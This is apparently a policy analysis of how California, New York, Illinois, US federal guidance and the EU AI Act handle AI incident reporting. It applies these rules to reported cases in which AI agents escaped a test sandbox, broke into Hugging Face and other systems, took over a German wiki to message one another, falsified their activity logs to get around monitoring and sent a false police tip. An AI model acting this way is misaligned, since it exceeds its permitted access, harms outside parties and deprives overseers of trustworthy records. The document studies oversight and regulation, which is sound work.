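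Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's notice therefore came too late to help with the defence, although it told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. (These included the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient.)

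OpenAI's repairs in early July fixed particular faults. Later it went further, stopping the tests, locking away the model mainly responsible and delaying some training of its most advanced models. It also began restricting internet access more tightly and using more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between late July and mid-August.

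OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the alert on July 19. The investigators also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of these terms. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where the report noted otherwise.

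The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not what OpenAI's managers had known in May or whether the repairs would work. METR also acknowledged that, because investigators depend on invitations, its report might discourage other developers from letting them in. This affected some of its staff's decisions in drafting and editing the report, though they stood by their conclusions.

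An inspector general or a court can act without a company's invitation. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the break-in, and in November the state sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit may eventually produce the internal records that METR could not examine, but it will take much longer than a few weeks.

### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

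In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The technology magazine Information Age reported that the government learned of the breach in September, so OpenAI would have discovered it in about August.

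In July, a model made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticised what they called a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

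| Incident | Agent acted | Firm discovered it | Affected party heard from firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | July 20 or 21 |
| Medicare portal | June | About August | September |
| Police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

Most of the delay in the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases came before the firms discovered the incidents. A legal reporting deadline would have made little difference, because these deadlines usually start when a firm discovers an incident. Better monitoring might have helped both firms discover them sooner.

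In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow to discover the breach and then slow to report it. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A firm that reports early risks getting the facts wrong, which is why the GDPR lets organisations report a data breach first and send the details later. No comparable American rule provided for an incomplete first report from OpenAI.

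Australia may have had a better channel for OpenAI's report than the general inbox the company emailed, since Fischer and Presta write that it "opted" for the inbox. There is stronger evidence that the United States lacked a channel. No federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents, and no federal office had the job of receiving the reports. Firms made their own arrangements. Anthropic told the federal government directly that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after failing to load the practice version. Software companies, by contrast, are used to receiving notices of flaws. OpenAI found a flaw in the software its agents had exploited before the July outage, and had notified the software's maker by July 8.

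Some firms were less forthcoming. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Better monitoring would not have made these cases public if the firms already knew about them.

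### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and legislators narrowed most of them in the summer of 2025. The table compares the July draft with the definitions that became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the draft, and the committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), contains the final definitions.

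| Kind of incident | Reportable under the July draft | Reportable under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Always | Only if this results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Yes | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | If this causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if this causes death or bodily injury |
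| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always | Only if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, the law would not require the developer to tell California unless someone was hurt as a result.

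A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Legislators lowered the number of people from 100 in the July draft.

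### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the full reporting section.

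The report can be brief. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a short and plain statement, and indicate whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers and the public file through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public.

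Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office could learn about dangers from the summaries before an incident, though the developer writes the assessment and decides what the summary includes.

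All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting law does not require the developer to tell the victim. If the Medicare breach had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have met its duty under this section by reporting it to California without telling Australia.

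From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This is useful when there are many incidents, but if the office has reviewed only one or two, it may have to leave out almost everything of interest to keep the developer anonymous. An annual total would also have been of little use to the Wisconsin crash investigators, who needed individual complaints to trace the GM fault.

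### Why the break-in did not count

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is clearly true for three of the four kinds of incident, since the break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

The rule on deception is less clear. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, contrary to what KQED reported. METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. The remaining question is whether they did so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which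 suggests that it took the wider danger seriously. But catastrophe here means mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a reasonable official could conclude that cheating on a test fell well short of showing that risk.

Developers make this judgment first, because they decide whether to file. GM's reporting deadline similarly depended on GM's own decision that a safety defect existed. A developer that interprets "materially" strictly will report very little, and the state may never learn that the developer decided not to file.

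The July draft would have been easier to apply because it did not require showing a higher catastrophic risk, and it covered a loss of control that caused financial or property damage. The break-in would probably have qualified. Even then, the report might have added little, because OpenAI disclosed its involvement the day after making the connection and later published far more than a short statement. The narrower definition matters more in cases like the hijacked German website, where the developer did not volunteer the information.

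### An intake with little to receive

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said it was "no secret" that none of the leading companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, which means legislators had set the thresholds above any known incident.

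Confidentiality makes her doubt hard to resolve. An empty portal could mean that no critical safety incidents have occurred, that developers have not detected them, or that developers are ignoring the law. The FDA could compare hospitals' reports of deaths with manufacturers' and see that some were missing, but outsiders have no second set of reports to compare with California's.

In May 2026 METR published a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from a restricted environment or covering their tracks. Few if any of these seem likely to have met California's definition, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

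Cal OES defends the narrow threshold. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The earlier cases support the concern about a broader rule. If developers had to report every stolen password or test that went wrong, an emergency office could spend its time on routine security problems, and the threat of a fine would encourage defensive reporting. The high threshold in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act serves the same purpose.

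But the European threshold triggers a report near the start of an attack, when other people can protect themselves. California's usually triggers one only after someone has died or been injured. An FDA official feared the same delay if the agency stopped collecting malfunction reports.

The risk of overload also looks small for now. If the four companies had reported all 44 incidents in METR's study, the imaginary office in the queue example, with its 600 staff-hours a week, could have given each a ten-hour review in less than a week. Investigating them properly would be harder. Three people spent six days at OpenAI on part of a single incident, which comes to 144 hours if each worked eight hours a day, not counting their work elsewhere. Inquiries of that size into all 44 would take about 6,300 hours, or a year's work for a little over three full-time investigators. The state could afford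 three salaries, but it might struggle to hire people with the right skills, and it would need the power to see the companies' records.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office defended SB 53 differently, saying it was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The law does require the state's technology department to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027. However, those recommendations concern which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to reconsider that definition without being prompted.

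The strongest reason for the narrow threshold may be political. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign". He believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for a stronger SB 53.

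### The audits California postponed, then dropped

SB 1047 would also have required annual audits by outside firms. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed adding a similar requirement to SB 53, with auditors checking whether developers were following their own safety plans. The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement from the California bill to satisfy its opponents. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement for small companies, California's was removed before it became law.

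Delaying the audit requirement made sense. If it had applied in 2026, developers would have competed for very few qualified auditors or hired unqualified ones. A fixed date several years away would have given accounting and security firms a reason to train staff, because they could expect paying clients. Dropping the requirement removed that incentive, so SB 53 does nothing to make auditors easier to find in 2030.

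### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but, according to Fischer and Presta, define reportable incidents in essentially the same way as California.

The two states' shorter deadlines fix the less important fault in California's law, because a shorter deadline helps only when an incident qualifies for reporting. Had the new laws applied in 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach within three days of discovering it, if the breach met the definition. It almost certainly would not have, because it affected a statistics portal and injured nobody. The false police tip would not have qualified either.

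New York's RAISE Act created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Staff who do both jobs can use the reports to decide what to look for when they check compliance. In California, an emergency office receives the reports instead. It is unclear how many people New York or Illinois will have reading reports when the reporting duties begin.

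Matias and Zhang, who study the social effects of technology, argue that the RAISE Act gives some developers reason to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable because no standards exist for AI incidents. The FDA found in the 1980s that reports are difficult to compare without a common vocabulary. Matias and Zhang also point out that developers often cannot see what happens to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. If a downloaded model causes harm, the developer may not report it because it never finds out.

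### A federal process without a federal duty

The federal government has worked in the opposite order from California, starting with definitions and a reporting channel. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, as Raunak and Cihon explained in *AI Incident Management* (2026) at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The workshop had more than 400 participants. Its report, which NIST announced that November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed information sharing and a clear division of responsibilities as future work.

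The incidents sped up federal action. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip in October, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must "immediately disclose" incidents and quickly remedy any harm, but it had no reporting process in place. According to Hoefer, the task force chose Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, to design one at its first formal meeting the following week.

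At that October 15 meeting, the task force also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks, including whether developers can control their models and who is accountable for them.

The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents include running drills, preserving evidence, setting up a channel for outsiders to report problems, telling affected parties and notifying the government. The last two directly address the failures in the Medicare case.

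The document defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent, because the agent was following someone's instructions. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition well, and Hoefer argues that the visa applications do too. The document also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. What OpenAI observed in late May, six weeks before the break-in, would have met one definition or the other.

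The federal definition is therefore broader than California's, but no company has to use it. The NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged organisations to adopt the practices, which is the most an agency can do with voluntary guidance. Companies also have a reason to hold back. Hoefer points out that a candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would be very useful to someone suing the company.

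SB 53 could link the two systems. Cal OES may designate federal rules, or even a guidance document, as a substitute for California's reporting requirements if they are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the federal version would then break state law if it failed to comply. Voluntary guidance could therefore become binding, but few developers would exchange a duty that almost never applies for one that might apply several times a year.

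The general federal duty to report cyberattacks is no further along. Congress passed it for critical infrastructure in 2022, but the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has added technical detail to its voluntary form. Hospitals waited almost as long for the FDA's final rule on device reports, but the law already required them to report during that time.

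### The December and January deadlines

The September accord contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published a schedule on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

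These commitments could improve detection, and slow detection caused much of the delay in the 2026 incidents. But they are voluntary, they don't require a company to report an incident to anyone, and the auditors have no deadline.

California's legislators thought the auditing industry might need until 2030. The companies now have four weeks to hire auditors, and the field has probably not grown much since then. The order is also awkward, because an auditor hired by the end of December will start a month before the minimum standards are due. The SEC postponed its first control audits because the auditors' standard was not ready. The White House could make a similar change without a formal rule, but the schedule sets no date for the auditors to finish, so there is no such deadline to postpone.

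## The EU AI Act's two duties to report serious incidents

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union already has a legal duty to report serious AI incidents. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two such duties. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and has applied since August 2025. Article 73 covers AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring and exam grading. It formally took effect in August 2026, but probably no company will have to report under it before December 2027, because legislators postponed the rules that decide which systems it covers.

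### What counts as serious

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the Act. A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
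- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than California's. If a hiring system illegally rejected older applicants, the incident could qualify even though nobody was physically injured. Property damage can also qualify without reaching $1 billion. But one of the four harms must have happened, so near misses do not count.

### Article 55 and general-purpose models

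A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies often build products on it. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning those powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires providers to keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Where appropriate, providers must also tell national authorities.

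The EU's code of practice for these models sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of them. Companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the code, but signing is voluntary, and a company that complies in some other way has only Article 55's vaguer wording to follow.

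The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies that fear the AI Office, but a private claimant could still use the reported facts in a lawsuit.

### Article 73 and high-risk systems

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, hiring, grading students and running water or electricity supplies. Annex I lists product laws, and AI in the products they cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, can also be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened.

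| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law affecting people in several countries | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

These deadlines are outer limits, and a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or probably did. GM could delay its reporting deadline by delaying its decision about whether a defect existed, but the Article 73 deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a slow search for the cause should not extend it. A provider could still argue that it did not know of a "serious incident" until it knew that AI had played a part.

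The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The duties to report and to fix therefore take effect together, whereas under the Cyber Resilience Act the duty to fix flaws takes effect 15 months after the duty to report them.

The authority has a deadline too, and must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. Under the EU's general product rules, these measures can include withdrawing a dangerous product from sale. Few of the regulators described so far have had such a firm limit, but seven days may be too short. Article 73 allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. If a provider files a few lines on day 2 and the full account on day 15, and the first filing starts the authority's clock,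 the authority would have to act by day 9, six days before it received the full account.

Article 73 also sets no consequence for an authority that misses the seven-day limit. If a market surveillance authority does nothing in that time, the AI system stays in use. Britain's National Crime Agency, by contrast, has a strong reason to meet its own seven-day limit, because its silence counts as consent to the payment.

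Article 73 is also meant to avoid duplicate reports. If AI in a medical device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under the device rules. It must file a report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft almost eight weeks late, on 26 September (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*). According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft sets out the duties of different kinds of company, explains how these duties fit with other EU reporting rules and includes a template. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

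### Three dates for each duty

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty formally applies | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Companies have to report | From 2 August 2025 for new models and 2 August 2027 for older ones | Probably from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Regulator can impose fines | From 2 August 2026 | Once the duty has practical effect |
| Receiving body | AI Office, with full powers from 2 August 2026 | National authorities, which member states had to name by 2 August 2025 |

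Article 55 effectively carried no penalties in its first year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes supervision that year as very cooperative.

Until August 2026 the AI Office could not issue fines under the Act. It also could not demand documents, evaluate a model or require access to one, so it had no legal means of checking a report that seemed incomplete. The template came out three months after the duty began. A year without fines can help companies learn to comply, but the office would have learned more during that year if it had had the power to question them.

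### Whether Article 73 applies to anything yet

In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act's timetable. The changes were in force by 29 July, four days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. The Omnibus was the AI part of the Commission's November 2025 package. Legislators are still negotiating the part on data breaches.

Under the amended Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk and the requirements for such systems. Those sections apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 73 is in Chapter IX and is not among the exceptions, so it began to apply on 2 August 2026.

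Article 73 binds only providers of "high-risk AI systems", and the test that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. On the most natural reading, no system currently counts as high-risk, so no provider has to report under Article 73.

A court could disagree. The annexes already describe the systems in detail, and a judge might treat "high-risk" as a description that anyone can apply today. The legislators also postponed three sections by name but did not postpone Article 73, and the omission could have been deliberate.

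Article 111 makes that reading hard to sustain. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if their design changes significantly from that date. If that date is December 2027, the Act, including Article 73, does not yet apply to any Annex III system on sale today. The phrase is ambiguous because parts of Chapter III start on different dates, and some already apply. But the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes it to mean the postponed date for Annex III systems, and the postponement would achieve little otherwise.

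Article 73 has therefore probably had no practical effect since August 2026. If a grading system wrongly fails thousands of students this winter, its maker may be held responsible under data protection or discrimination law, but would probably not have to report the incident under the AI Act.

The same provision will keep the number of reports low after December 2027. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to report an incident. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The Cyber Resilience Act does the opposite, applying its reporting duty to old products that its duty to fix will never apply to. A gradual start would give national authorities time to learn, but it also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigning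 a system, even if a redesign would improve it.

### The readiness trigger that legislators dropped

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. These standards turn general requirements, such as adequate accuracy or human oversight, into tests an engineer can carry out.

The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start six months after it decided that enough standards or other guidance existed for Annex III uses, and 12 months after that decision for Annex I products. Even without that decision, the rules would have started by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

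The European Parliament and the member states removed the trigger and kept the final dates, mainly to give companies certainty. With the trigger, if the Commission had declared the standards ready in December 2026, the rules for hiring systems would have started six months later, in June 2027. If it had never made a decision, the rules would have started in December 2027. A company planning a product in the summer of 2026 could not have known which date to prepare for.

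Because the AI Act set final dates, its trigger could only have made the rules apply earlier. The trigger for the European drug database had no final date, so it risked delaying the rules indefinitely. By dropping the AI Act's trigger, legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for a date that everyone could plan around. This was reasonable if they thought the standards were unlikely to be finished much before the end of 2027.

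Fixed dates do not ensure that the standards will be ready. If the standards are late again, the EU must either apply the rules without them or change the law a second time. The SEC faced the same choice with audits for small companies and kept postponing the date until Congress abolished the duty.

It is less clear why reporting had to wait for the standards. A company needs the standards to prove that its system is accurate enough, but not to tell an authority that the system has contributed to a death. The reporting duty lost its practical effect because it depends on the same definition of high-risk as the design requirements. Legislators could have applied that definition early for reporting alone. Companies would then have had to work out sooner which of their systems were high-risk, and some would have misclassified them.

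The proposed trigger also depended on standards for companies rather than on anyone's ability to handle the reports, much as the European drug audit depended on software. A national authority with no staff would not have delayed the start.

### Moving supervision to the AI Office

Under the original Act, national authorities would have received most reports about high-risk systems. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two large groups of AI systems: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups will report serious incidents to the AI Office.

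If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its own models, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office, whereas a small German company that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Companies also report to national authorities for some systems built on their own models, including those in Annex I products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police, border agencies, courts and banks.

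As with drug reports, central reporting should make patterns across countries easier to see. The AI Office also supervises the underlying model, so it can examine the model and the system together.

But the reporting provision only requires the office to pass the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a tool harms people in Poland and the provider's representative is in Ireland, the office must tell the Irish authority. The provision doesn't require it to tell the Polish authority, though it may well do so. Under the original arrangement, Poland would have received the report first.

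The change also moves work to the AI Office, which will be subject to the deadlines in Article 73 for these systems, including the seven-day limit for taking measures. National authorities can also ask it to examine a suspected breach, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

The office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff, from companies that break the rules for these systems. The US Office for Civil Rights, which depends on Congress for its budget, would probably have welcomed such a power. But the power does not cover the cost of reading reports from companies that have done nothing wrong, and the money arrives after the work is done.

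### Who reads the reports

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit within the AI Office responsible for enforcement had 36 people when the office gained its enforcement powers. A panel of independent scientists can also warn the office about dangerous models, and Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

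The unit's 36 people may be enough to handle incidents at the largest developers. At 1,700 hours a year each, they would have about 61,000 hours in total. METR documented 44 agent incidents, and investigating all of them with inquiries on the scale of METR's would take about a tenth of that time. But the unit must also evaluate models and check companies' documents, and a formal investigation takes longer than a technical inquiry because its evidence has to survive a challenge in court.

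It is harder to check companies' claims than to read their reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a letter on this problem, sent to EU leaders in November by several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify details such as evaluation results and computing power. NHTSA's "honor system" for car makers had the same weakness.

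The AI Office has taken a less demanding step in the same direction by opening channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could reveal incidents that a developer has missed or kept quiet.

National capacity is much less certain. Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority and publish its contact details by 2 August 2025. The Act also requires these authorities to have enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other fields. It is unclear how many of the 27 countries have done both. A government can name an authority by giving the task to an existing agency without adding staff.

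Member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. The first reports were due in August 2025 and the next are due in August 2027, four months before the first incident reports on high-risk systems could arrive under Article 73. The 2027 reports could serve as a readiness check, but the Act provides only for discussion and possible recommendations. A poor result would not delay the duty to report incidents or oblige a government to hire anyone. The Commission's review of whether the AI Office needs more resources is due by August 2028, eight months after incident reports could start arriving.

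The schedule for detecting incidents is similarly tight. Providers must monitor how their high-risk systems perform after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for their monitoring plans. If it takes until then, providers will have three months to set up the monitoring that is supposed to find incidents.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

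OpenAI has already notified the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 required the notification.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market.

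The answer depends partly on the model. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. If only that model had been involved, the exclusion would probably have applied. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, and Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report. This is the stronger argument, because Sol had already been released when it was tested.

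The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents reached real computers, it would be odd to treat their escape as a real-world test, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the test from the internet.

It is also unclear whether the break-in did enough harm to require a report. It killed nobody, and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure that suffered irreversible disruption. OpenAI could have argued that the harm to property was not serious, but the code of practice suggests otherwise because it sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

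The exclusion leaves a large gap for the most capable models, which companies test internally before anyone else can use them. California's law covers internal use but requires a report only if the consequences are far more serious.

### Two incidents that outsiders found

Two other incidents make OpenAI's approach to reporting harder to judge.

| Incident | Who found it | Formal report to the AI Office |
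|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Yes |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | None by 18 September 2026 |

OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts on it, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report but would not give its date. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Regnier added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must state precisely what measures a company plans to take.

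Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month, says that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The Next Web's account is more likely to be right, because a named official confirmed it. If so, OpenAI may have done more than the law required, as Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the takeover.

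In the third case, researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. A narrow interpretation would be consistent with filing no report about RubyGems, but not with filing one about the wiki.

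People outside OpenAI detected all three incidents, so the AI Office's new channels for complaints and whistleblowers may be more useful in such cases than a shorter deadline.

### From requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. It sent them to several providers of general-purpose models, and asked those whose models carry systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. The office titled each one a "simple request". Under the amended Act's rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but can be fined for a misleading answer. If the same approach applies to models, the office began with a milder option than demanding answers by formal decision, which it can also do.

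In October the Commission wanted more information about two particular incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews treated the two cases as the first test of the EU's enforcement of the Act in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. It is unclear whether those documents included OpenAI's formal notice of the break-in.

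The finding is a good argument for giving a regulator powers as soon as it starts to receive reports. If the office had found the same documents insufficient in July, it could only have asked for better ones.

In November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission further asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that, well over a year after Article 55 took effect, the AI Office did not think the reports it had received covered every incident.

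By early December, nearly 20 weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Article 55 gives the AI Office no deadline comparable to the seven days in Article 73. Still, 20 weeks is short compared with the six years the Irish regulator took to fine Meta.

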